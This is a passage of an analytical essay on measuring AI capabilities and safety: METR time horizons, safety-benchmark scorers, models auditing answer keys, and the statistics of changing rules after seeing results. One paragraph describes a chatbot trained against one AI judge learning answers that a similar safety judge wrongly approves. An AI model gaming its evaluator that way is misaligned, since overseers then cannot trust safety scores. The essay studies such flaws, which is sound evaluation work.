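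The problem with the old penalty was that it pulled slopes towards zero. Pulling them towards their average instead improved the predictions, and a stronger pull improved them more.

Nguyen and Fithian started from the shared-slope curve and used a spline, a smooth curve built from several pieces, to let a task's difficulty depend more flexibly on its length. They scored the predictions on held-out families in 12 ways, and their two versions did better than the shared-slope curve on all 12. The gain came mostly from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, which were strong models in the GPT-4 era. For the strongest recent models, the old and new curves nearly coincide.

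The spline is almost flat between 2 and 30 minutes because tasks in that range are about equally hard for AI, so a small improvement can produce a large rise in the time horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 50% of three-minute tasks and 46% of 30-minute tasks. If its successor does four percentage points better at both lengths, the horizon rises tenfold, from three minutes to 30. Another tenfold rise, from 30 minutes to five hours, is much harder to achieve.

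The 80% horizon is more contentious. Moss (2026), in *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, argued that METR's figures were about ten times too long, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon more than the easy ones raise it. Barry's results make an error that large seem unlikely, at least on METR's own tasks. One of the eleven methods, which smooths the observed success rates, put the 80% horizon of Opus 4.6 at a little over an hour, about the same as METR's curve.

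The choice of curve sometimes has little effect on how models rank. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) used mathematical programming puzzles to compare METR's logistic curve with one in which success decays exponentially as tasks take longer, and both gave much the same ranking. The study treats the logistic curve as a convenient shape, not an account of how a model's reasoning breaks down. That is good enough for ranking models, but the choice matters more to someone who plans to act when a horizon passes eight hours. Cross-validation will help them least, because it can't test a curve on tasks longer than any in the suite.

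### Rough human times and a steady trend

How long a task takes a person is a matter of fact, but METR's figures are rough. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 longest tasks. Barry estimated that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of three of the true figure, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four.

Errors this large probably make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to top the list if someone overestimated its length than if someone underestimated it. The longest horizons are therefore probably too long as well. Barry added more noise to the data, measured how much the horizons grew, and extrapolated backwards to estimate them without noise. This correction shortened Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 25% to 40%, though Barry could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

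Another correction, in the opposite direction, accounts for failed human attempts. METR averages only the successful ones, and people who give up would presumably have needed longer. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, posted on 29 November, that including failed attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If METR's human times were all off by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would rise or fall by a factor of 2.3.

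The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of that analysis, mostly because multiplying every horizon by the same number doesn't change how fast the horizons double. Suppose three models, released a year apart, have horizons of one, two and four hours. If every task takes people 2.3 times as long as METR thought, the horizons become 2.3, 4.6 and 9.2 hours, and they still double every year. An error changes the doubling time only if it affects early and late models differently, and ErnestScribbler describes one that might. If METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, it would have underestimated how long those tasks take, making recent progress look too slow. Checking this requires data that METR has not released.

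So the trend is more robust than any single time-horizon estimate, and Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that growth has been exponential either. But these checks all used the same METR tasks. When METR changed the tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell by about a fifth, twice as much as in any of ErnestScribbler's variations.

### Deciding which tasks matter

About 15% of METR's tasks are public. When Barry left them out, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all the drop came from a handful of public tasks in machine-learning research. The previous model, Opus 4.5, had never succeeded on one of these tasks, while Opus 4.6 succeeded every time. The success rate on three others rose from between 25% and 50% to between 86% and 100%.

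If Opus 4.6 had learned the answers in training, leaving those tasks out would correct an error. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR found no sign of memorisation in simple checks. The tasks all involve optimising something, and Opus 4.6 seems to be generally good at that kind of work. If its success was genuine, removing the tasks just gives less weight to something it does well. An analyst could still prefer the private tasks as a precaution, but the evidence doesn't make this necessary.

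The weight given to each task is also partly a choice about what to measure. A family of 16 similar tasks has 16 times the influence of a standalone task if every task counts equally, but the same influence if every family does. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so this family counts four times as much as the standalone task. Nguyen and Fithian point out that such weights amount to a choice of which prediction problems to average over. Barry found that dropping METR's weights changed the horizons by less than 10%, so the choice makes little difference in this case.

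Measures of fit cannot justify these choices, because they show only how well a curve predicts results on tasks already chosen. Even a perfect prediction of every coding result would not be a reason to care about coding rather than teaching or nursing. Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask before relying on a time horizon. The first is whether solving the tasks makes a system "capable" in the sense people want, and they assume that it does. Their plots address only the last two, which are whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal jumps in the horizon mean equal gains.

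*How to game the METR plot* (shash42, 2025) argues that the suite covers what AI companies train their models to do, such as machine learning and cybersecurity. It also points out that the suite then had only 14 tasks in the range that mattered most, so one or two extra successes could lengthen a horizon noticeably. METR has since added more long tasks, which deals with the second complaint. The first matters if the horizon is used to measure AI ability in general, but not if someone only wants to know how good AI is at machine learning.

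METR's open-ended tasks of November 2026 are partly an answer to that complaint. They cover work that AI would need to do to automate AI research, the subject of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of the tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers considered none of the designs useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Models are also improving at designing tests. METR rated Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", while models a year earlier had been clearly below it.

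Epoch AI found a similar gap with tasks from its own staff's work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two of them have the highest scores on Epoch AI's own index, which combines many benchmarks. These results are compatible, since the index may well measure benchmark performance accurately, but a manager at Epoch AI has good reason to give more weight to the work tasks.

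The success rate that defines the horizon is also a choice. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* replaces the fixed 50% with the success rate of METR's human testers, so a model's horizon is the longest task on which it is more reliable than they are. In METR's data, the horizon defined this way doubled every 1.9 months, while the 50% horizon doubled every 6.8 months over the same period. The human comparison is a reasonable choice for estimating when AI will outperform people, but the fixed rate may be better for comparing two models.

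As with Laudan's rules of method, evidence can count against a choice of tasks once someone has specified the aim. For example, people who want to forecast when AI will automate research can check whether longer horizons on METR's suite have accompanied more useful work in laboratories. If the suite failed that check, METR would have a factual reason to change it.

### Reporting every defensible analysis

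When several analyses are defensible, researchers can run all of them and publish the range of results, a practice known as multiverse analysis. They list the choices an informed person might make, discard those that are mistakes, and run the combinations of the rest. Readers can then see whether a claim depends on a single choice. The table shows this range for the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, using Barry's figures. It omits METR's old penalised curve because that curve was wrong.

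| Curve | Tasks | Adjusted for rough human times | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's corrected curve | All | No | 11h 59m |
| One slope shared by all models | All | No | about 8h 20m |
| METR's corrected curve | All | Yes | 7h 38m |
| METR's corrected curve | Private only | No | 7h 11m |
| METR's corrected curve | Private only | Yes | 5h 20m |
| At least a 0.5% failure rate on every task | Private only | Yes | 5h 9m |

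Every row supports the claim that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of more than five hours. Only the first two support a horizon longer than an eight-hour working day. If a company had promised extra safeguards at eight hours, the choice of analysis would have determined whether it had to introduce them.

The middle of the table is not automatically the best estimate, because an analyst could shift it by adding several rows based on the same idea. All six rows use tasks from one suite, so the table leaves out the uncertainty about which tasks METR wrote. Barry considers that the largest uncertainty. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives METR's 95% interval for Opus 4.6 as 5.3 to 66 hours, much wider than the spread in the table.

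The same approach works for safety tests. In *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied five benchmarks that measure how often a model gives harmful answers. All five base their categories of harm on AI companies' usage policies, so people might expect them to agree. Each benchmark has a set of prompts and a scorer, which is another AI model with instructions for deciding whether an answer is unsafe. They combined every set of prompts with every scorer, making 25 tests, and ran them on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged the same answer.

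When models answered prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the benchmark's own scorer rated 97% of the answers unsafe. The JailbreakBench scorer, which requires specific harmful details, rated about 12% of the same answers unsafe. Across the study, changing the scorer typically moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did, with a median standard deviation of 15.5 percentage points versus 9.9. This was true for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the difference suggestive.

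The safest and least safe models kept roughly the same rank throughout, and Google's Gemma 2 was always among the three safest. The middle of the ranking was much less stable, and one model fine-tuned for finance moved across nine of the 13 positions. A buyer comparing two mid-ranked models could find either one safer, depending on the benchmark.

Agreement between benchmarks also depended on the type of harm. A rank correlation is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order and about 0 when their orders are unrelated. For fraud, the average correlation between different benchmarks was 0.84. For privacy it was only 0.29. Within a single benchmark, the privacy ranking had an average correlation of 0.69 with the rankings for other harms. A model's privacy ranking therefore depended more on which benchmark was used than on any aspect of privacy that the benchmarks measured in common.

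Khan and Hadfield-Menell recommend that developers publish the full scoring method, list the protocols they considered, and show how the result changes under different ones. This would make some disagreements easy to resolve. A scorer that calls nearly every answer unsafe cannot separate careful models from careless ones, so Khan and Hadfield-Menell left the ForbiddenQuestions scorer out of their rankings. Other disagreements would remain, such as how to score answers about how surveillance cameras can reveal private information. Some scorers penalise any substantive explanation, while others penalise only instructions that a person could follow. Collecting more answers would show more precisely how often each scorer labels answers unsafe, but it would not settle whether the explanation is harmful.

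## The circle of checking a test with the models it tests

The scorers that Khan and Hadfield-Menell compared were AI models, and auditors now use AI models to check answer keys as well. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4*, the web page of a benchmark of several hundred unpublished mathematics problems, carried a notice in May 2026 that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI was thus using models to check the answers it had used to measure models' mathematical ability. People trust models with such a review largely because the models do well on mathematics tests, which also depend on answer keys.

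### The problem of the criterion

Philosophers call this circle the problem of the criterion. The ancient Greek sceptics used it against anyone who claimed to know anything, and the American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived it in a 1973 lecture. Chisholm imagined someone sorting a pile of apples into good ones and bad ones. The sorter needs a test for good apples, but can only find out whether the test works by trying it on apples already known to be good. In general terms:

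1. To tell which claims are sound, people need a sound standard.
2. To tell whether a standard is sound, they need to see whether it gives the right verdict on claims they already know to be sound.
3. So they cannot begin with either.

A sceptic accepts the conclusion. Chisholm's "methodists" reject the first half of the difficulty by adopting a standard and accepting whatever it approves. "Particularists", such as Chisholm, start from cases they are sure of and look for a standard that fits them. He thought the methodist's choice of standard was arbitrary, but admitted that his own answer also begged the question against the sceptic.

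Anyone who reads a leaderboard at face value is a methodist, because they judge every answer by the answer key. An auditor who rejects a key because it gives 54 for 7 × 8 is a particularist, and is plainly right. But a typical FrontierMath problem takes a research mathematician hours, and the hardest take days, so an auditor of that benchmark has few obvious answers to check the key against.

### A detector and the waves it was meant to find

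In *Changing Order* (1985), the British sociologist of science Harry Collins described the same circle in laboratories. In 1969 the physicist Joseph Weber reported that large aluminium bars were picking up gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time. The signals were much stronger than most physicists thought possible. Other groups built detectors and found nothing. Either there were no such waves or the new detectors were bad. Physicists needed a good detector to learn whether the waves existed, but they couldn't tell whether a detector was good without knowing whether there were waves for it to detect. Collins called this the experimenters' regress. He argued that experiments alone could not end it, and that physicists ended it partly by judging one another's competence and reputation.

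Allan Franklin, a physicist turned historian and philosopher of experiment, replied in 1994 that Weber's critics had good reasons for rejecting his results. They calibrated their detectors by sending pulses of known energy into the bars, and their method of analysis detected these pulses better than Weber's did. Weber objected that real waves might produce a different kind of signal, so the critics also ran his method on their own data and still found nothing. Weber had also reported signals that arrived at the same moment in his detector and in one at Rochester, but the two laboratories had recorded the time differently, and the matching signals were in fact more than four hours apart.

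Collins was right that calibration assumes the pulse is enough like a wave. But that is a much smaller assumption than "this detector works", and physicists can test it by varying the pulse. The mistake about the clocks did not depend on that assumption. Franklin has the stronger argument because the critics had several checks, and no single mistake would have spoiled all of them.

### Better thermometers without a correct one

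The Austrian philosopher Otto Neurath compared people revising their knowledge to sailors who must rebuild their ship at sea. They can replace any plank while standing on the others, but they can never bring the ship into dock and start again. The comparison shows how people can revise a standard without a perfect one to guide them, but not how to find the part that is faulty. People could revise a standard this way and make it worse.

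Hasok Chang's *Inventing Temperature* (2004) describes how scientists improved a standard while still relying on it. To find out whether mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter, they needed to know the temperature by some other means, but every other thermometer depended on a similar assumption. They started from the sense of touch. Tubes of liquid with no scale agreed with touch well enough that scientists gave them some trust, and then used them to correct it. Lukewarm water feels warm to a cold hand and cool to a hot one, but the liquid in the tube stands at the same height in either case. Scientists then used the tubes to find events that always happen at nearly the same temperature, such as the boiling of water, and used those events to mark numerical scales.

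In the 1840s the French chemist and physicist Henri Victor Regnault compared types of thermometer by checking only whether instruments of the same type agreed with each other, without assuming that any type was correct. Mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass gave increasingly different readings at high temperatures, while air thermometers filled to different densities still agreed closely, so he preferred air thermometers. Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration, in which people use an imperfect standard to build a better one and then use the better one to correct the first. Regnault's test could show that a type of thermometer was unreliable but not that it was right, since instruments that agree may all be wrong by the same amount.

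### Who decided that the key was wrong

Epoch AI believed that most of the errors flagged in May were real, but promised corrected scores only after a "thorough human review". In June, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* reported that Epoch AI had corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350. That is about 30 more problems than the third flagged in May, so the first list of flags was not final. Scores rose sharply, but the ranking of the models changed little.

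The stable ranking is mildly reassuring. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that language models acting as judges give higher scores to models similar to themselves. If the reviewing models had biased the FrontierMath key towards their own answers, the models most similar to them should have risen in the ranking. But an error common to all the leading models would not have shown up in the ranking.

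Liang Yue and Eric Vance, of the University of Colorado Boulder, gave 5,406 questions from the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU to 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that on 69 questions all 12 models chose the same answer and the key gave a different one. The key was wrong on 63 of these questions, and the other six remain unresolved. The models' answer was right on 61 of the 63.

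People made the final judgments here too, but in two groups. Experts had already reviewed 34 of the 69 questions for *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), which estimated that 6.49% of the benchmark's questions contain errors. These experts did not know how 2026 models would answer, so their verdicts are good independent evidence, although their corrections have been public since 2024 and the models may have learned some of them. Yue and Vance judged another 29 themselves, after the models' agreement had drawn attention to those questions.

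For *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), physicists supplied 50 unpublished research calculations with their own solutions. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra missed only one in the final scoring, but at first it seemed to have got several others wrong too. When the organisers went back to the experts who wrote those other problems, the experts found subtle errors in their own solutions. After they corrected the errors, Astra's answer was right in every case.

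| Test | What raised the doubt | Who made the final judgment |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | An AI-assisted review | Epoch AI, which promised human review of the flags |
| MMLU | 12 models unanimously contradicting the key | Earlier expert reviewers for 34 keys, Yue and Vance for 29 |
| TheoPhysEval | Answers that differed from the solutions | The physicists who had written the solutions |

The models' expertise in mathematics or physics matters little in cases like these. One disputed MMLU question concerns an American who imports an entertainment system from China. According to the key, US net exports and GDP both fall. All 12 models answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same. A reader can settle this without trusting any of them, because GDP counts what a country produces. The purchase adds to consumption, the import subtracts the same amount from net exports, and the two cancel.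 The models' answers only had to draw attention to the question, and even an unreliable reviewer can usefully do that if someone else can work out the answer.

Proof checkers reduce the need for trust further. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos* describes a benchmark of 68 problems whose solutions must be written in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof. However, the formal statement can still fail to match the problem that mathematicians had in mind. AI translated 18 of the 68 statements into Lean, and Epoch AI, whose staff are not Lean experts, warned that some might contain mistakes.

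### When every model makes the same mistake

Models' objections are often wrong. In November 2026 a widely shared post claimed that Claude Opus 5.5 had found 872 major errors in published astrophysics papers. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) reports the view of astrophysicist Paul Torrey, who examined a few of the papers he knew. The first supposed error was a statement that simulations matched observations. Torrey thought the statement was perhaps generous, but supported by evidence and not an error. A few cases cannot show how many of the 872 objections are wrong, but they show why the final step needs someone who can reject a model's objection.

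Asking more models is a limited safeguard because models often make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions and found that those that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) found a similar pattern in questions about images, so it treats unanimous disagreement with the answer key only as a "candidate" for an error in the key.

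A unanimous objection is stronger evidence when models rarely share mistakes. Suppose that 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong and that the models unanimously reject 40% of those, about the rate for the known errors in the MMLU study. If they also unanimously reject 0.1% of the correct keys, about 95% of their objections will be right. If they unanimously reject 5% of the correct keys, only about 30% will be. The six unresolved MMLU questions are about 0.1% of the total, so the first case roughly describes MMLU. Unanimous objections are likely to be less reliable on harder material. *Unanimously Wrong* (2026), which used some fairly small models, found that when eight candidate answers to a medical question all agreed, they were wrong in 13% to 22% of cases on three benchmarks and in 79% on a fourth, much harder one.

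Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for what a second reviewer adds. If two reviewers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and ρ is the correlation between their errors, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 10% of false claims and their errors are independent, both accept only 1% of them. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, the figure measured for models' written verdicts, they both accept about 3.3%. Choosing the second model from a different family reduced the correlation but had no consistent effect on how many false claims both accepted.

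They also applied a test much like Regnault's. They asked each model about a claim and its opposite, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. A model that accepts both has made a mistake, which can be detected without an answer key. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the test caught between 30% and 78% of the errors that two models' written verdicts shared. In the rest, both models accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. No consistency test can find these errors, because neither model contradicted itself.

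New evidence is more effective than another opinion at getting models to abandon wrong answers. In the *Unanimously Wrong* experiments, an instruction to play devil's advocate overturned none of 746 unanimous votes. When the models instead received documents containing evidence against their answer, they gave up only 3.3% to 5.5% of their right answers and 14% to 26.5% of their wrong ones, though they still kept most of the wrong ones.

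### Errors that nobody flags

All three corrections began with a disagreement or with a flag from an AI-assisted review. If the key and the tested models make the same mistake, there is no disagreement, and a reviewing model that shares the mistake will not flag it, so the tested models get credit for a wrong answer.

One physics audit lets us estimate how many faulty questions a search can miss if it covers only those a model fails. Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists examine 308 apparent errors on six benchmarks. The physicists attributed 194 to the benchmark, 95 to the grading and only 19 to the model. On four of the benchmarks, they looked only at questions that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had failed in every attempt. On CMT-Benchmark, a set of 50 questions about the physics of materials, they examined every question and found 30 faulty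 ones. GPT-5.6 Sol had at least one accepted answer on 36 of the 50, so a search of the 14 it always failed would have missed at least 16 of the faulty questions. Many of the faults were gaps in the question rather than wrong answers in the key, so the model sometimes deserved the credit it received.

Waiting for unanimity also misses errors. According to EconoTimes, the 12 models unanimously disagreed with the answer key on only 34 of the 85 MMLU questions that experts had already corrected. They did not necessarily share the key's error on the other 51, since one dissenting model breaks unanimity, but some models probably did. *Are We Done with MMLU?* points out that a model that gives a wrong official answer may have memorised it.

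Answer keys written with AI help are more likely to contain mistakes that the tested model also makes. Chandra and colleagues disclose that some of their experts used AI tools to solve the problems they contributed. If a tool misled one of these experts, Astra might make the same mistake and receive full marks.

The obvious remedy is to check some of the questions on which all the models agree. *From Small to Large* (2026) did this for a medical benchmark. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions, including 60 drawn at random from those that all twelve tested models had answered correctly. It was not shown the models' answers or told which group a question came from. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published key, still rejected the key in 125 of the 136 cases Opus had flagged. Dropping those questions raised every model's score by two or three points and barely changed the ranking.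 The design is careful, but an AI auditor may share the errors it is looking for. Clinicians can now review the flagged questions, and they are more likely to find shared errors if they also check some questions that Opus passed.

Physicists who search for gravitational waves also test their analysis by planting false signals. In 2010 a small team secretly added one to the data of the LIGO detectors, and the analysts found it. Benchmark auditors could likewise put wrong answers into a copy of an answer key and count how many the reviewers catch. This would measure how well the reviewers find the kinds of errors that were planted. As with Weber's pulses, someone could still object that the real errors are different.

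### Judgments with no separate check

The ten models tested in *ELBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI in education, behaved much like the 12 in the MMLU study. On 53 of 500 questions about developing pupils' character, all ten chose the same answer, one that differed from the key. But *ELBench* treats these as the models' errors, arguing that they prefer gentle, elaborate replies to ones that serve the stated goal. In one question about responsibility, the key's answer tells pupils that standing by while a classmate is bullied is itself wrong, but every model chose a gentler answer that asks pupils to consider other people's perspectives.

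That diagnosis may be correct, but nobody can derive the answer as they can for the question about imports. A school could try both replies and see which pupils later step in to help. Laudan would have approved, since this tests a means to an aim. The trial would settle the matter only for teachers who agree that they want to teach pupils to step in and that the reply should be judged by its results.

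Safety tests contain questions of both kinds. An engineer can run attack code on an isolated computer to see whether it works. The question of whether it is harmful to explain how surveillance cameras reveal private information is closer to the bullying question. If ten models label such an explanation harmless but it is marked harmful in the answer key, the key could be too strict, or developers could have trained all ten models to be too lenient.

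Training makes the second possibility serious. *Taught Alike, Graded Alike*, a paper by Yue and Vance listed by OpenTrain AI, describes an experiment with 144 reward models, which score answers while another model is in training. Every language model that acted as a judge passed its errors on to the reward models it was used to train. If a developer trains a chatbot with one judge and then tests its safety with a similar one, the chatbot may have learned to give answers that the second judge wrongly approves.

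### Whether gradual correction answers the regress

Suppose an answer key for 1,000 questions contains 100 errors, and the models all give the same answer to each question. They repeat the key's error on 15 of those 100 questions and answer the other 85 correctly. They also get 10 questions wrong where the key is right. That produces 95 disputes with the key.

| How the auditor settles the 95 disputes | Errors left in the key | Models' score on the new key | Models' true score |
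|---|---|---|---|
| Experts work out each answer correctly | 15 | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| The models' answer always replaces the key's | 25 | 100% | 97.5% |

Both methods improve the key, and the second is cheaper. However, the second ends all disagreement, so further rounds with the same models will find nothing, and the perfect score will look like confirmation that the key is correct. The experts' key still has 15 errors, but the experts can find them later by sampling questions on which everyone agrees, or when a new model with different faults gives answers that conflict with the key.

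Gradual correction does not refute Chisholm's sceptic, because at any moment the experts rely on methods that they have not checked and that somebody could question. But the sceptic's argument would apply equally to thermometers, and few people doubt that thermometers got better. Collins's regress is a more practical worry, because it implies that people in a real dispute may have no good reason to prefer one side. Mutual correction answers that worry when the checks can go wrong in different ways and can contradict the person making the revision. The physicists in TheoPhysEval, for example, had good reason to defend their own solutions, but a calculation made them change their minds.

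With a question like the one about bullying, the same procedure only adds another check that itself needs checking. An auditor can ask more models, but their agreement may come from similar training. If the auditor changed all 53 disputed answers in *ELBench* to match the models, the models would no longer lose marks on those questions, but the auditor would know no more than before about how to teach responsibility.

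## Changing a rule after the results are known

Epoch AI corrected the FrontierMath answer key after models had taken the test, and most of the other revisions described so far also came after the results they affected. Statisticians usually warn against this, because someone who already knows the results can pick a rule that gives the verdict they want. The objection has four steps:

1. Passing a test supports a claim only if the claim could have failed.
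2. If people may choose the rule after seeing the results, and have enough rules to choose from, they can always find one that the claim passes.
3. So the claim could not have failed.
4. So passing does not support it.

Of the five ways of comparing Claude Opus 4.5 with GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, two made the newer model's lead significant at the 0.005 level, and two others did not even at 0.05. With only these five to choose from, an analyst who had seen the results could have reported either verdict and given a respectable reason for it.

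This is a serious problem for the same-grounds thesis, because test results often prompt people to revise a standard. But the second step assumes that people can choose almost any new rule. If they must give a reason for the rule and accept whatever else that reason implies, they have far fewer rules to choose from.

### Unreported choices and early stopping

The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken argued in 2013 that honest researchers can make this mistake even if they run only one analysis. A p-value describes how often a procedure would produce results this extreme if there were no effect, so it depends on what the researcher would have done with different data. One of their examples was a 2011 study of extrasensory perception by the psychologist Daryl Bem. Students guessed the positions of hidden pictures and did better than chance with erotic pictures but not with others. If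 they had succeeded only with the other pictures, or if only the women had succeeded, Bem could have reported that instead. The chance of finding something to report by luck alone was therefore higher than 5%.

Someone comparing two AI models has similar freedom. Four either-or choices, such as which scaffold to use and whether to drop unreliable tasks, allow 16 different analyses. If the models were equally good and the analyses were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 56%. The analyses share data, so the actual chance is lower, but it can still be well above 5%.

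The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers file a dated plan of their tests and analysis before they collect data. Readers can then see where the report departs from the plan. Preregistration is less reliable for AI benchmarks than for drug trials, because a developer can run a public benchmark privately overnight and then register a plan that is sure to succeed. It works better if an outside group holds the test items. A preregistered rule can still be wrong. If a registered answer key marks correct code as wrong, the evaluator should correct the key, disclose the change and report both scores.

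Stopping a test when the result looks good causes the same problem. Suppose two models are equally good, and an evaluator compares them after each of five equal batches of tasks, stopping as soon as p falls below 0.05. The chance of wrongly finding a difference is about 14% rather than 5%. It rises to about 19% with ten checks and approaches 100% with no limit on the number of checks. Medical researchers who want the option of stopping early can set a stricter threshold for every check. With five checks, a threshold of about 0.016 keeps the overall rate at 5%.

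### Does the reason for stopping matter?

Some statisticians think that the reason for stopping a test is irrelevant to the evidence. Suppose two evaluators compare a new model with an old one, task by task, and both record nine wins and three losses for the new model, with the last loss on the twelfth task. The first had planned to use 12 tasks, and the second had planned to stop at the third loss. Testing the hypothesis that the models are equally good, the first evaluator gets a one-sided p-value of 0.073 and the second gets 0.033 from the same results.

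According to the likelihood principle, the two evaluators have the same evidence. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability of the observed data if that hypothesis is true. If θ is the new model's chance of winning a task, the likelihood is 220θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the first plan and 55θ⁹(1 − θ)³ under the second. The constants cancel in the ratio of the likelihoods for two values of θ, so under either plan the results are about 4.8 times as probable if θ is 75% as they are if θ is 50%. The p-value differs between the plans because it also counts results that nobody observed.

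Leonard Savage and Dennis Lindley, two leading defenders of Bayesian statistics, accepted the likelihood principle and its consequence that a researcher's rule for when to stop collecting data doesn't by itself change what the data show. In 1962 Allan Birnbaum offered a proof of the principle from two others that many of its opponents accepted. If the principle is correct, the ban on stopping early is open to challenge.

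The philosopher Deborah Mayo, who defended significance thresholds with Hand, replies that evidence for a claim depends on how well the method would have revealed the claim to be false if it were. Evaluators who keep adding tasks until an ordinary 95% interval excludes "no difference" are certain to succeed eventually, even if the models are equal, so such a result does not test the claim. Mayo argues that the stopping plan matters because it changes how often the method goes wrong, and that the evaluator's private intentions matter only insofar as they affect that error rate. In 2014 she also argued that Birnbaum's proof is invalid.

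Bayesians can answer that if the evaluator names a definite alternative in advance, continuing to test does not guarantee support for it. If the models are equal, the probability that the results will ever favour that alternative by 20 to 1 is at most one in 20, however long the evaluator continues. So the certain success in Mayo's example comes from the ordinary interval, not from likelihoods in general.

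The two sides have partly different goals. Someone deciding what to believe about one pair of models can reasonably ask only how well each hypothesis explains the results. An institute that certifies hundreds of models also needs to know how often its procedure will mislead people, and for that purpose Mayo has the stronger argument. But the one-in-20 limit shows that a measure built from likelihoods can also control errors, and statisticians have since used this idea to develop a way of choosing alpha after seeing the results.

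### A threshold chosen after the data

Suppose an analyst reports significance at 0.01 whenever p is at most 0.01, and otherwise uses 0.05. Both levels are conventional, but choosing between them after seeing p does harm. Koning (2023), in *Post-hoc α Hypothesis Testing and the Post-hoc p-value*, measures this harm by giving each false rejection a penalty of 1 divided by the reported alpha, then averaging the penalties over all the tests in which there is no real effect. The penalty for a false rejection is therefore 100 at 0.01 and 20 at 0.05.

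With a fixed alpha of 0.05, false rejections occur 5% of the time, so the average penalty is 0.05 × 20 = 1. A fixed alpha of 0.01 also gives 1. Under the analyst's flexible rule, p is at most 0.01 in 1% of tests, which contributes 0.01 × 100 = 1, and between 0.01 and 0.05 in another 4%, which contributes 0.04 × 20 = 0.8. The total is 1.8, which exceeds the maximum of 1 for a valid rule. If the analyst always reports p as the alpha, the average penalty is infinite.

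In 1,000 comparisons of equally good models, the flexible rule would produce about 10 false claims at 0.01 and 40 at 0.05. A fixed alpha of 0.05 would also produce about 50 false claims, but the flexible rule makes about 10 of them look much stronger by reporting them at 0.01.

E-values solve this problem. An e-value, E, is a measure of evidence that is never negative and averages at most 1 when there is no real effect. The analyst rejects "no effect" at level alpha when E is at least 1/alpha, so rejection at 0.05 requires an E of 20. The proof that alpha can wait until after the data is short:

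1. If the analyst rejects, the penalty is 1/alpha, which is no more than E.
2. If the analyst does not reject, the penalty is zero, which is also no more than E.
3. So the penalty never exceeds E, whatever alpha the analyst chose and whenever they chose it.
4. E averages at most 1 when there is no real effect, so the penalty does too.

One way to get an e-value is to bet against "no effect" at fair odds. Take the tasks that only one of two models solved. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any such task, so a bet on the newer model that multiplies the stake by 1.4 for each win and 0.6 for each loss leaves it unchanged on average. Suppose the newer model wins 65 of these tasks and loses 35, a 30-task lead like Claude Opus 4.5's over GPT-5. A stake of 1 then grows to 1.4⁶⁵ × 0.6³⁵, or about 54. That is enough to reject "no effect" at the 0.05 level but not at 0.01,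 which requires 100.

### When the decision changes too

People often change the decision, as well as the threshold, once they know the results. *Beyond Neyman-Pearson* (Grünwald, 2022) gives the example of a vaccine trial whose planners intend to vaccinate everyone over 60 if the result is significant. The result turns out to be very strong, and the virus is spreading faster than expected, so they consider vaccinating everyone over 40. Vaccinating this larger group would do more good if the vaccine works and more harm if it doesn't.

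Grünwald shows what can go wrong with p-values in a simple version. There are three possible actions, which would cause 20, 100 or 500 units of harm if the vaccine is useless, and the planners want the average harm in that case to be at most 1. They take an action only if p times its harm is at most 1. However, officials decide which action to put forward after seeing the data. They propose the mildest when p is above 0.02, the middle one when it is between 0.001 and 0.02, and the most drastic when it is lower still. The planners then take the mildest action only if p is at most 0.05, and the middle one only if p is at most 0.01, so the average harm is

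0.03 × 20 + 0.009 × 100 + 0.001 × 500 = 2,

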